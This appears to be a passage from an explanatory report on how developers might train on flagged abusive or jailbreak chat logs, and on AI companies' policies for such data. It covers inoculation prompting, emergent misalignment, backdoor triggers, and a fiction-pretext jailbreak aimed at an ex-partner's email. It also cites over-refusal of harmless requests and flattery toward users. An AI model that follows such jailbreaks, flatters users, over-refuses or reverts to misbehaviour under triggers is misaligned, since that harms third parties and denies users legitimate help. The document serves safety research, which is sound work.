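Maini and colleagues set rules for the refusals they generated from the worst web pages. The model writing them had to acknowledge the request without judging the user, decline clearly, explain briefly why the request was harmful and suggest an alternative where possible. The researchers then tested their finished model on 300 harmless requests about controversial topics and found no increase in refusals, though the paper's introduction mentions a modest one. The WildTeaming experiments showed that a model can refuse far too many harmless requests when its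 training data contains refusals but no helpful answers to similar harmless prompts.

A developer also has to decide which replies to replace. To keep the good ones, a reviewer or a model must judge each reply. If either missed two sentences in a long piece of fiction, the successful jailbreak would stay in the training data. Replacing every reply in a flagged conversation is probably safer. It would discard two sound refusals in the example, but a current model can easily write new ones. The main danger is that the jailbreak also works on that model.

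### Training against bad replies

Replacing a reply gives the model no information about what was wrong with the old one. Developers can also use the old reply as a negative example, training the model to be less likely to produce it.

*The CRINGE Loss* describes an early form of this. For each token of a bad reply, the method picks an alternative at random from the model's own top predictions, favouring the likelier ones, and then compares the two:

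$$L_{\text{bad}} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,s^- - s^+}\right)$$

Here $s^-$ is the model's score for the bad token and $s^+$ is its score for the alternative. The loss is 2.13 if the bad token scores two points higher and 0.13 if it scores two points lower, so training pushes the bad token's score below the alternative's. Good examples use the ordinary loss, and a constant sets the weight of the bad examples.

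The researchers applied this to a 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot, which gave safe replies to 59.4% of toxic messages. One round of training raised the rate to 94.5%. They then had the model write more replies, labelled these with a classifier and trained it again, raising the rate to 99.9%. Its replies in ordinary conversation matched human ones slightly better than before. An older method, which lowers the probability of bad tokens without choosing an alternative, reached 86.7%.

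The 99.9% figure probably overstates how well the method works, because the same classifier labelled the extra training replies and scored the test, but a separate check with Perspective also supported the method. Safe replies weren't always good. For example, the model answered one obscene message with sympathy, followed by "Do you have any pets? I have a cat."

This loss applies to every token in the bad reply. The third reply in the example is mostly harmless fiction, so using all of it as a negative example would also discourage the model from writing fiction. To avoid this, the developer would need to mark only the two sentences that contain the trick.

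Preference methods such as DPO handle this better because they compare the bad reply with a good one. The developer could copy the third reply and change only those two sentences. Everything before the first change would then have the same probability in both versions and cancel out of the DPO loss. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), a study of ways to make models less toxic, notes that DPO also penalizes moving away from the original model, which helps preserve the model's other abilities.

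But DPO can make the logged reply very unlikely without making the better one any more likely, and the model may then write another harmful reply. Results also depend on the pretraining data. Li and colleagues found that training on pairs worked much better when that data had included some 4chan text.

### Labelling harmful text

A developer can also train on harmful text but label it, so that the model learns to write that way only when the label is present. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, call this conditional training. A classifier $R$ scores each sentence $x_i$, and a marker $c_i$ goes in front of it, meaning "good" if the score is at least $t$ and "bad" otherwise. The model learns to predict the markers and the sentences together:

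$$L = -\log p_\theta(c_1, x_1, c_2, x_2, \ldots, c_n, x_n)$$

When people use the model, the developer starts its output with the "good" marker.

In tests on models with 124 million parameters, conditional training reduced the average toxicity of unprompted text from 0.0141 to 0.0011, on a scale where 1 means certainly toxic. Filtering also reduced toxicity, but it made the model worse at guessing the last word of a passage. Conditional training made it slightly better, which suggests that the model still learned something useful from the labelled text. However, when another model searched for prompts that would produce toxic replies, the replies became more toxic over ten rounds, with no sign of levelling off.

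Labels work best if they are present from the start of training. Korbak and colleagues tested how often models revealed personal details. The score was 0.0013 with labels throughout training and 0.0018 with labels added halfway through, where lower is better. Maini and colleagues saw a larger difference when they scattered a warning marker through unsafe web pages during pretraining. As the finished model wrote a reply, the system repeatedly discarded the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the marker. After the maths training that weakens safety, this model complied with about 8% of harmful requests, compared with about 30% for a model that first saw the marker in fine-tuning. The comparison may not be entirely fair, because the better model also seems to have benefited from the rewritten pages and refusals.

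This is discouraging for chat logs, which developers mostly use in the later stages of training.

Later work has tried other kinds of label. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that starting a model's output with Wikipedia's web address made the output less toxic. This worked better if the model had learned to associate text with its source, and it required no toxicity labels. Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, labelled text by quality. Adding these labels to the maths and code in a 7.5-billion-parameter model's pretraining data raised its average benchmark score from 43.1 to 48.7. In fine-tuning, where they put the label in a hidden instruction before each conversation, the gains were only 0.8 to 1.7 points. A developer could label chat logs in the same way, but these experiments measured ability, not safety.

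In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) let text labelled as unwanted change only a small reserved set of weights, which they set to zero after training. They used this method to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of general ability, the method removed more of that knowledge than filtering did, but training on everything else was about 6% less efficient.

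The method also handled labelling mistakes better. In a smaller test, the unwanted material was Spanish text, and the researchers deliberately left some of it unlabelled. Training on the unlabelled text still mainly changed the reserved weights. This would be useful for chat logs, because abuse detectors miss a lot of abuse. But removing a habit such as rudeness may be harder than removing knowledge of a school subject or a language.

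### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting leaves the bad reply in the training data but adds an instruction that asks for it. The developer removes the instruction before anyone uses the model. Two groups published the method in October 2025: Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. For a user's message $x$, a reply $y$ and an added instruction $i$, the training loss is

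$$L = -\log p_\theta(y \mid i, x)$$

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad reply less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. For example, if the instruction raises a token's probability from one in a hundred to one half, its loss falls from 4.6 to 0.69. In one demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When the instruction was removed after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

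The experiment closest to training on hostile chats used replies from a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. Wichers and colleagues chose 24,000 exchanges in which the reply was both persuasive and toxic, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write the replies. Four of the five instructions added during training, such as one asking for a "very mean and disrespectful" response, made the model less abusive than a model trained without them and given a safety instruction at test time. The fifth, which asked for a reply that would trigger a moderation system, didn't work.

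Inoculation can also prevent emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause it, and almost eliminated the broad misbehaviour. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset, such as writing insecure code. A developer who used this instruction with the example conversation might keep the chatbot from becoming generally malicious but still teach it to help people break into email accounts.

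The method also gave some protection against poisoning. The researchers trained a model on insecure code that appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger. When they added an instruction saying that the assistant was evil only if it received "an unusual token", the trigger largely stopped causing broader misbehaviour. They didn't need to know the trigger or which examples contained it.

#### How the behaviour comes back

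Much of the suppressed behaviour can return if a later prompt resembles the training instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, and the model gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." In another experiment, they trained a model on answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, it called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same format as the training examples. They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and seven of them called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time when given no instruction. Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100% in the nine models where inoculation had worked. Even telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the behaviour back.

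Which model wrote the replies also matters. After training on wrong trivia answers it had written itself, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time when the training instruction was restored. The rate was 21.6% when another model had written the wrong answers. Logged replies usually come from an older model than the one in training, so inoculation may work less well on them.

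*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that revive the most bad behaviour produce internal activity closer to that of the training context, which could help developers find dangerous prompts before release. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the instruction as a kind of backdoor trigger and tests further training that requires the model to give its normal answers even when the instruction is present.

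Wichers and colleagues found other weaknesses. An instruction to treat the user's solution as correct became much less effective when "Respond" replaced "Behave". Early tests suggested that inoculation weakens with longer training. In two of six models, inoculation also made the model more likely to misbehave when asked to.

#### Inoculating only some examples

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, reduced the problem by treating clean and bad examples differently. In their main experiments, only 5% of the available examples were clean. They repeated these to make up 25% of the training data and paired them with varied prompts that didn't request the bad behaviour. They gave all the other examples the inoculation instruction. In all six setups, the bad behaviour appeared less often under unrelated prompts than after ordinary inoculation.

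Mislabelling bad examples as clean made the unwanted behaviour considerably more common, while inoculating clean examples by mistake did little harm. A developer using this method on chat logs should therefore treat a reply as clean only when confident that it is.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to replace the instruction with an invented token. Before post-training, they trained their model on documents describing a mode, named by this token, in which AI systems may misbehave. They then trained it on risky advice with the token present. Without the token, the model gave bad advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. But ordinary inoculation worked better, similar prompts could still bring back the behaviour, and the results didn't carry over reliably to a smaller or a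 larger model.

For the example conversation, inoculation has little advantage over replacing the third reply. It makes more sense when a fault runs through most of an otherwise useful dataset. Flattery is a good candidate, since users often reward it and an abuse filter won't find it. Wichers and colleagues made a small model less likely to agree with wrong answers by adding instructions saying the user was right. Instructions to praise the user mostly failed to do this, so a developer has to identify the fault fairly precisely.

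### Rewriting the conversation

The methods so far leave the user's own words in the training data. To protect privacy, a developer can have a model write a new conversation with the same kind of attack but different people and details. In the example, the rewrite might keep the fictional pretext and the pressure after a refusal, but change the relationship, the account and the plot of the novel. The new conversation would also need a safe reply, because it would still contain the attack.

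*Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) tests rewriting on clinical records. Rewriting gave a relatively good balance between protecting patients and keeping the data useful for training, and the balance improved when the rewriting model reasoned for longer. The study also tests a version that summarises each record and then expands the summary into a new record, since a summary leaves out many individual details. Chat logs may be harder to rewrite, because a jailbreak often depends on its exact wording, which a summary could lose.

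Ordinary rewriting gives no guarantee that a telling detail won't survive, and privacy law may still cover the result if someone can trace it to a person. Differential privacy does provide a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any one person's data can change the output of a process $A$:

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S]$$

Here $D$ and $D'$ are two datasets that differ only in one person's data, $S$ is any set of possible outputs, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, including someone's chats can make any result at most about 11% more likely. If $\varepsilon$ is 3, it can make a result up to about 20 times as likely. To apply this to chat logs, a developer would train a text generator while limiting each user's effect on its weights and adding random noise. Any text the generator wrote would have the same protection.

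Differential privacy suits common attacks and ordinary hostility better than the rare attacks that developers most need to find. The generator could learn the WildChat jailbreak that 211 people had sent, because no single person's data would matter much. If only one user has sent a new jailbreak, the generator must behave almost as if that jailbreak were not in its training data.

### Separate classifiers and test sets

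Developers can use abusive or adversarial conversations to train a safety classifier while keeping them out of the chatbot's training data. A few dozen real examples can be enough to start updating the classifier.

Testing a model on a conversation doesn't change the model's weights, but the conversation has to stay out of training. Otherwise, a model could memorise the right response to the novel-scene jailbreak and pass the test even if it would fail on a slightly different story. The prompt has to stay out of training even if the developer pairs it with a new answer, because the prompt is what makes the test difficult.

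Users send the same jailbreaks so often that a developer who split a log at random would put many of them in both the training and test sets. Removing exact copies isn't enough, because paraphrases and synthetic variants cause the same problem and are harder to detect. It is safer to group similar attacks and assign each whole group to either training or testing. The developer should do this before generating any variants.

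The model can't learn from attacks reserved for testing, but passing a very small test is only weak evidence that it resists attacks. If a model resists all of 200 independent attacks, its true failure rate on attacks of that kind could still be about 1.5%.

### The example conversation under each method

| Method | What the developer keeps | Which model gets it | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
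| Replace the answer | The user's messages, with new replies | The chatbot | The jailbreak works on the model writing the replies, or the chatbot learns to refuse novelists |
| Train against the reply | The third reply, paired with a corrected copy | The chatbot | The chatbot avoids this reply but writes another harmful one |
| Label the reply | The transcript, with the third reply marked as bad | The chatbot | The chatbot learns the trick, and a user finds a prompt that brings it out |
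| Inoculate | The transcript, plus an instruction asking for harmful help | The chatbot | The chatbot learns the trick, and similar instructions bring back the behaviour |
| Rewrite | A new conversation with a similar attack and a safe reply | The rewriting model, then the chatbot or a classifier | A detail identifies someone, or the attack no longer works |
| Train a classifier | The jailbreak and the third reply, labelled harmful | The classifier | The classifier learns to block harmless fiction |
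| Test | The conversation up to the jailbreak | Each new model, without training on it | A copy or variant gets into the training data |

A developer can combine several of these uses. The developer could train the chatbot on the jailbreak paired with a new answer, and use the old reply both as a negative example and to help train a classifier. Testing the chatbot would then require a different jailbreak. If only the classifier had trained on the conversation, the conversation could still be a fair test of the chatbot alone, but not of the chatbot and classifier together.

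## What AI companies say they do with flagged conversations

A company's policies describe what it may do with conversations, which can be much more than it does. Anthropic and OpenAI both allow themselves to train on consumers' chats unless the user opts out, and neither promises to keep abusive or adversarial conversations out of training. Anthropic reserves the right to use conversations that its systems have flagged as possible breaches of its rules, even if the user has opted out. OpenAI doesn't mention flagged conversations when it explains how it trains on chats.

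### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's current privacy policy took effect on July 8, 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, recorded the changes from the previous version. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* lists the storage periods for consumers. OpenAI's help page *How your data is used to improve model performance*, as it stood in August 2026, is the main document on training on chats.

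| | Anthropic (Claude) | OpenAI (ChatGPT) |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats | May train on them unless the user opts out | May train on them unless the user opts out |
| Flagged chats after an opt-out | May still use them, including to train safety models | Gives no rule |
| Rated chats after an opt-out | May train on the whole conversation | May train on the whole conversation |
| Private modes | Doesn't use incognito chats to improve Claude | Doesn't train on temporary chats unless the user saves them |
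| Chats the user deletes | Deletes them within 30 days, with exceptions for law and rule-breaking | Deletes them within 30 days, with exceptions for law, security and de-identified chats |
| Longer storage | Flagged chats up to 2 years, rated chats 5 years | May keep chats longer for legal or security reasons |
| Business customers | Doesn't train on their chats unless they opt in or send feedback | Doesn't train on their chats unless they opt in, for example by sending feedback |

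Even if the user in the example conversation had opted out of training, the thumbs up would still let either company train on the whole conversation, including the insults and the jailbreak. At Anthropic, a safety flag would also allow some uses of the conversation, even if the user hadn't rated anything.

OpenAI recently added the exception for ratings to its help page. In the March 13, 2026 version, OpenAI said only that it would not train on new conversations after a user opted out. The company may have changed its practice, or it may have only begun to describe an existing one.

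The two opt-outs treat older chats differently. OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations. Anthropic says it will stop using previous chats as well, although it won't remove them from models it has already trained or from training runs in progress. It also promises not to train future models on deleted chats, but doesn't say whether that promise covers flagged chats, which it may keep for longer.

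Private modes have limits too. According to *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, OpenAI may keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety reasons. If the user saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary one, and the user's training setting applies. Anthropic promises not to use incognito chats to improve Claude, but it is unclear whether this rules out using a flagged incognito chat to train a safety classifier, which is a separate model.

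### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Two comparisons cover other American companies. In May, ConductAtlas (2026) reviewed 34 documents from ten AI platforms. An earlier Stanford University study led by Jennifer King examined 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that all six companies used chats for training by default and that only some let consumers opt out.

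Google uses Gemini conversations to improve its models when the Gemini Apps Activity setting is on. Turning it off doesn't prevent all such use, and human reviewers read some of the conversations. ConductAtlas found that only logged-in users can opt out of having xAI train on their Grok chats. xAI's terms also give it a permanent licence to what users submit.

ConductAtlas recorded that Meta has a broad licence to content people share on its products, but recorded no way for consumers to opt out of training. The Stanford team found that Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon routinely combine chats with information from their other products, such as searches or purchases. Microsoft says it collects data from children but doesn't use it to build language models.

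ConductAtlas found an exception for safety or security reviews at only two of the ten platforms, Anthropic and the coding tool Cursor. Cursor promises not to train on a user's content without explicit agreement, but its privacy policy makes an exception for inputs flagged for security review. ConductAtlas marked such exceptions as "not described" for OpenAI, Google and xAI.

That label is weak evidence that a company does nothing with flagged chats. ConductAtlas also marked human review as "not described" for OpenAI, but OpenAI now tells consumers that authorised staff and contractors may read their chats to investigate abuse or security incidents, among other reasons. If a user opts out, they can't read the user's chats to improve models, but they can still read them to investigate abuse.

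ConductAtlas did not report that any of the ten platforms promised to exclude abusive conversations, but it compared training permissions and opt-outs, not filters. The Stanford team asked whether companies train on chats, what personal data they collect for this purpose and what choices users have. The answers would not show whether a company filters out abusive conversations.

### Anthropic's exception for flagged conversations

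Anthropic's exception for flagged conversations is older than its current practice of training on consumer chats by default. In an earlier version of its *Privacy Policy*, the company promised not to train on conversations unless its systems had flagged them for review or the user had reported them or opted in. The permitted uses of flagged conversations already included training models for its Trust and Safety team.

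Anthropic's general rule on training changed in autumn 2025. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until October 8 to decide whether to allow training and said new users would choose at signup. Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) described it as a switch from opt-in to opt-out and noted that flagged content remained an exception.

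In the announcement, Anthropic gave safety as one reason to take part, saying that users' data would help its detection systems become more accurate and flag fewer harmless conversations. This is a plausible use for ordinary chats, since developers need harmless examples to set a classifier's threshold.

Under its current privacy policy, Anthropic may use flagged conversations to detect harmful content, enforce its policies or "advance AI safety research", even if the user has opted out. The company also says it separates flagged content from the user's ID and trains internal "classification and generative models" for trust and safety. The classification models are presumably safety classifiers. Anthropic doesn't explain what the generative models do, but they might write artificial attacks for training classifiers.

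After a flagged conversation is de-linked from a user, Anthropic may connect it to them again to enforce its rules. This could help the company act against an account that repeatedly tries to break into other people's email. It also means that de-linking gives users less privacy than the word suggests.

The July 2026 revision widened the exception. According to ConductAtlas's comparison, the passage on training safety models previously covered content flagged for possibly breaking the Usage Policy, and now also covers content flagged as harmful, whether or not the user is suspected of breaking a rule. The new wording might cover a chat in which a victim pastes a partner's threats.

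The July entry in Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* summarised the main changes for users, including new details about connected apps and age checks, but didn't mention the wider wording on flagged content. The company told users that they can control whether their conversations improve its models, but didn't repeat the exception.

### Whether flagged conversations can train Claude

Anthropic is clearly allowed to train safety models on flagged conversations without the user's permission. It is harder to tell whether it may also train Claude on them, because four of its documents give different descriptions of how it uses chats.

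| Document | Chats it covers | Models or stages it names |
|---|---|---|
| Help page on training | Chats the user allows and flagged chats | For flagged chats, models for the Safeguards team |
| Privacy policy, July 2026 | Chats unless the user opts out, plus flagged and rated chats | For flagged chats, trust and safety models, along with "model improvement" |
| Training notice, November 2026 | Rated chats, flagged chats and chats the user allows | Every stage from pretraining to safety tools |
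| EU summary, July 2026 | Rated chats, chats the user allows and employees' chats | Claude Opus 5 |

Anthropic's training notice explains how the company builds its models and uses personal data in the process. It lists flagged inputs and outputs among the sources of training data. It allows Anthropic to use any of the listed personal information for pretraining, for making a model helpful and safe, for safety tools and for research, with no exception for flagged conversations.

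European Union law requires companies to publish a summary of each general-purpose model's training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (July 23, 2026) covers Claude Opus 5. It mentions chats that users rated, chats they allowed Anthropic to use, and employees' use of internal versions of its models, but not flagged chats.

One explanation is that flagged conversations train only separate safety models. This matches the help page and would explain why the summary about Claude Opus 5 doesn't mention them. The training notice covers safety tools as well as Claude, so Anthropic might list flagged conversations there only because the tools use them. But the notice permits using flagged conversations at every stage, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

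Anthropic may also have reserved a right that it didn't use for this model, because the notice covers all its models, including future ones, while the EU summary covers only one. The documents date from July and November, so Anthropic could also have changed its practice or wording in between.

Alternatively, the EU summary may be incomplete. Anthropic describes the use of chats there in general terms and refers readers to the help page, which lists flagged conversations. Anthropic may have considered that reference sufficient.

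Small differences in wording aren't conclusive, because Anthropic doesn't use its terms consistently. The training notice refers to chats that users have "opted into" training, while the privacy policy allows training unless they opt out. The missing mention of flagged chats may be deliberate, but it could also be an oversight.

Even if the safety exception covers only separate models, a flagged conversation could still be used to train Claude in the ordinary way. If the user in the example had allowed training, the conversation would belong to a category named in the EU summary. The thumbs up also places it in a named category. None of the four documents states that a safety flag removes such a conversation from Claude's training data.

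Anthropic says it filters and scores its training data to remove illegal content, which would exclude some harmful conversations. It would not exclude all abusive or adversarial ones, because insulting a chatbot is usually legal, and so is requesting a scene in a novel.

### How long Anthropic keeps flagged conversations

When a consumer deletes a chat, Anthropic normally removes it from its systems within 30 days. If automated systems have flagged the chat as a violation, the company keeps the messages and replies for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. After the text is gone, the company can't train a new classifier on the scores alone, but they could still show that an account had repeatedly caused problems.

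These periods may not limit how long a flagged chat remains in training data. Anthropic says it may keep de-identified data longer for research or statistics, and that it separates flagged chats from user IDs before training safety models on them. The training notice gives no fixed limit for training data. The period depends on factors such as how long Anthropic needs the data for training and how long the resulting models stay in service.

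Anthropic may keep chats that users allow it to train on in its training systems for up to five years in de-identified form, compared with two years for flagged chats. A flagged chat from someone who allowed training could fall under both periods, and Anthropic doesn't say which would apply.

Anthropic's storage periods for business customers are similar, but its training rules are different. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same two-year and seven-year limits for flagged chats, and allows the company to keep flagged incognito chats beyond the usual 30 days. But Anthropic promises in *How do you use personal data in model training?* not to train on business customers' chats unless they join a partner programme, send feedback or otherwise opt in. The promise has no exception for flagged chats, so Anthropic can keep a business customer's chat to investigate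 misuse without having permission to train on it.

#### The rule for Mythos-class models

Some business customers have agreements under which Anthropic stores none of their prompts or replies, which is the strictest form of exclusion. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering these agreements by default for its most capable models, which it calls Mythos-class. The change first applied to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 and now also covers their 5.1 and 5.2 versions.

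Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) says the company keeps prompts and replies for 30 days because some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one succeeds. The rule didn't change how long Anthropic keeps consumer chats, since the company was already storing them.

By default, Anthropic's staff can't read stored business conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags a conversation, and the company logs each access. It deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires otherwise.

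The rule allows Anthropic to store conversations, but that alone doesn't permit training on them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic has said it won't train new Claude models on this data or use it for anything other than safety. This commitment is clearer than the company's statements about flagged consumer chats, but it covers harmless and abusive conversations alike and doesn't expressly rule out training a separate safety classifier.

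The 30-day minimum no longer applies to every business. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can temporarily use Fable models for their own internal applications without any storage. Anthropic intends this as an interim measure before a new system, planned in stages from autumn 2026, that will let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Real-time safety classifiers will still check their traffic, so Anthropic can block an attack without keeping a record of it.

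### OpenAI's opt-out and its EU summary

OpenAI promises that after a user opts out, it won't use new conversations "to train our models". Taken literally, this would cover safety classifiers as well as the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's opt-out would then be broader than Anthropic's, though both companies make an exception for ratings.

OpenAI's April privacy policy for South Korea (OpenAI, 2026) lists preventing fraud, crime and misuse as a purpose for using personal data. It separately describes training the models that power ChatGPT and directs users to the opt-out. The policy also allows OpenAI to use de-identified data to improve its services and conduct research. It doesn't explain whether the misuse provision or the de-identified data provision lets OpenAI train a classifier on a flagged chat from someone who has opted out.

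OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra*, dated September 2, 2026, broadly agrees with the help page. OpenAI may train the model on interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, subject to users' settings and opt-outs. The summary doesn't mention flagged conversations or the exception for ratings, but it refers readers to the help page.

In the summary, OpenAI says it did not train Astra on users' interactions with "the AI model", but did train it on interactions with its other services or products, including ChatGPT. The first answer is probably no because the public had not yet used Astra when OpenAI trained it. The chats would have come from people talking to earlier models.

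Anthropic answered yes to both questions for Claude Opus 5. This may reflect a real difference between the companies, because Anthropic mentions employees' use of unreleased models, which could include early versions of Opus 5. The companies may also have interpreted "the AI model" differently. Someone who compared only the ticked boxes could wrongly conclude that OpenAI doesn't train on conversations with its chatbots.

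OpenAI also says it screens its training data with keyword rules and classifiers to remove content that is illegal under EU law, and that it filters text more generally for quality and safety. These filters might remove some abusive chats, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they do, or whether they would remove the whole conversation or only the model's reply.

### What the EU summaries leave out

Companies must use a European Commission template to disclose whether they trained a model on user interactions, which services the data came from, and whether it consisted of text, images or something else. The Commission doesn't list safety flags, ratings or filters for abuse among the required details. It refers people to companies' privacy statements for more about personal data.

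A company can therefore answer the questions about user data without revealing how it treats flagged conversations. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to take action against companies that don't publish a summary. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. More summaries still won't show how companies treat flagged conversations unless companies volunteer the information or the template changes.

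Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed a way to grade these documents on 242 points, 14 of which concern user data. By January 12, 2026, they had found only five summaries to assess. They wrote that no major company that had released updated models had published one.

Many more summaries are now public. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website that applies the same approach, lists 80 summaries and 46 models that apparently need one but don't have it, including GPT-5.6 Sol. The site grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for how useful it is to people who want to exercise their rights.

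| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, received a low grade for the quality of its summary, while Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, received an A and an A+. The grades, high or low, don't show whether abusive chats are used for training, because most of the points concern other matters, such as web crawling.

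The Stanford researchers found that the privacy policies they studied also left out essential information about companies' practices. Some companies kept chat data indefinitely, and only some said they removed identifying information before training. The researchers recommended that companies ask for explicit permission before training on chats and filter out personal information by default.

Anthropic and OpenAI don't disclose in their policies how many flagged conversations they have trained on, or whether they mask the user's messages or replace the old replies. Those last two choices largely determine what a model learns. A user whose conversation was flagged by mistake can't find out from the policies whether the company used it for training.

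### What companies are known to have done

Published research gives some evidence of what companies do in practice. OpenAI has trained a moderation classifier partly on real traffic and built safety tests from real conversations. In its study of simulated deployment, it followed users' training settings, consistent with its current policy, but one study doesn't show what the company does elsewhere.

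Anthropic has measured its classifiers' false alarms on real Claude traffic, but its papers describe training the classifiers mostly on artificial examples. None of these papers describes training on users' flagged chats, although Anthropic's privacy policy explicitly allows it to train safety models on them.

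## Consent and privacy law

Companies defend training on ordinary chats partly by pointing out that users can opt out. When a company uses a flagged chat from someone who has opted out, as Anthropic's policy allows, it needs a different justification. It could argue that users who break the rules lose the right to refuse, or it could rely on privacy laws that sometimes allow the use of personal data without consent.

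### Whether rule-breakers lose the right to refuse

In the moral argument, the opt-out is part of a bargain. A user agrees to the provider's rules and in return gets the service and some control over their chats. The user in the example conversation broke the rules by trying to get into an ex-partner's email account, so by this reasoning they have little reason to object if the provider uses the attempt to stop similar ones. Most people accept similar reasoning when a shop keeps footage of a shoplifter, regardless of the shoplifter's wishes.

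The shop has a recording of the theft, but the chatbot company may know only that its software flagged the chat. In the audit by Zeng and colleagues, about seven in ten flagged turns were not mistreatment of the model. Detectors have improved since then, but a user who doesn't know about a flag still can't dispute it. If the software flags a victim's chat for quoting a partner's threats, the victim has done nothing to lose any right, so the argument can't justify using that chat.

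Some users break the rules but bear little responsibility for it. A person in a manic episode might rant at a chatbot for hours, and a twelve-year-old might insult it to see what happens. Someone considering suicide might ask for information that the rules forbid the model to give. People would badly want to keep chats like these private, and a company often can't tell them apart from deliberate misuse.

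Chats also contain information about people who never used the service. The example conversation might include the ex-partner's name, email address and habits. The rule against hacking exists to protect the ex-partner, who broke no rules and agreed to nothing, and the user's misbehavior doesn't give up the ex-partner's privacy.

Even where a user has lost the right to refuse, the company isn't necessarily free to use the chat however it likes. A shop can use its footage to identify the thief, but not in an advertisement. Preventing break-ins is a reason to train a safety classifier on the example conversation, but not to use it to improve a chatbot's fiction writing. The purpose matters more than which model the company trains, since teaching the chatbot itself to refuse the novel-scene jailbreak would also prevent harm.

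Supporters of the exception can reply that an opt-out without exceptions would protect attackers, because anyone planning to misuse a chatbot could turn off training first. The company would then learn less from the people it most needs to study. This is a good reason to let companies detect, store and investigate suspected attacks, but they can do this without training on the chats.

The reply is weaker for training. Attackers copy each other's prompts, so many of the same jailbreaks will turn up in chats the company has permission to use. If an attack appears only in an opted-out user's chat, the staff who investigate it could write new examples of the technique with invented people and details. A classifier update can start from a few dozen real examples, so the reply supports an exception for a small number of confirmed attacks, with personal details removed, but not for every chat a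 classifier flags. A company that wants such an exception could state it next to the opt-out setting, so that users see it before relying on the setting.

### Legitimate interest under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data. Consent is only one of six. Another is legitimate interest, which lets a company use data without permission if its reasons are good enough. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, explains in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) how they should apply this basis to AI models.

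The company has to pass three tests. Its interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest. Suppose the user in the example lives in France and has opted out, and the provider wants to train a safety classifier on the flagged chat.

The first test is easy to pass. The EDPB lists improving threat detection and detecting fraudulent behaviour as examples of interests that may be legitimate. It also lists developing a chatbot, so a company wanting to train its main model on the chat could probably pass too.

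Necessity is harder to show. The EDPB says that using personal data isn't necessary if the company could achieve its purpose just as effectively without it. Sharma and colleagues succeeded with mostly synthetic examples, which makes it harder to argue that a weapons classifier needs users' chats. The argument is stronger for self-harm, where Markov and colleagues saw a large benefit from real traffic, though synthetic text has improved since. A company could probably justify using some recent attacks of a new kind much more easily than every flagged chat from the past two years.

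Regulators should also consider how much personal data the company uses. In the example, the classifier needs to learn that the novel is a pretext, and it can do that without the ex-partner's real name. The EDPB suggests replacing names and email addresses with fake ones when the real ones don't matter for training.

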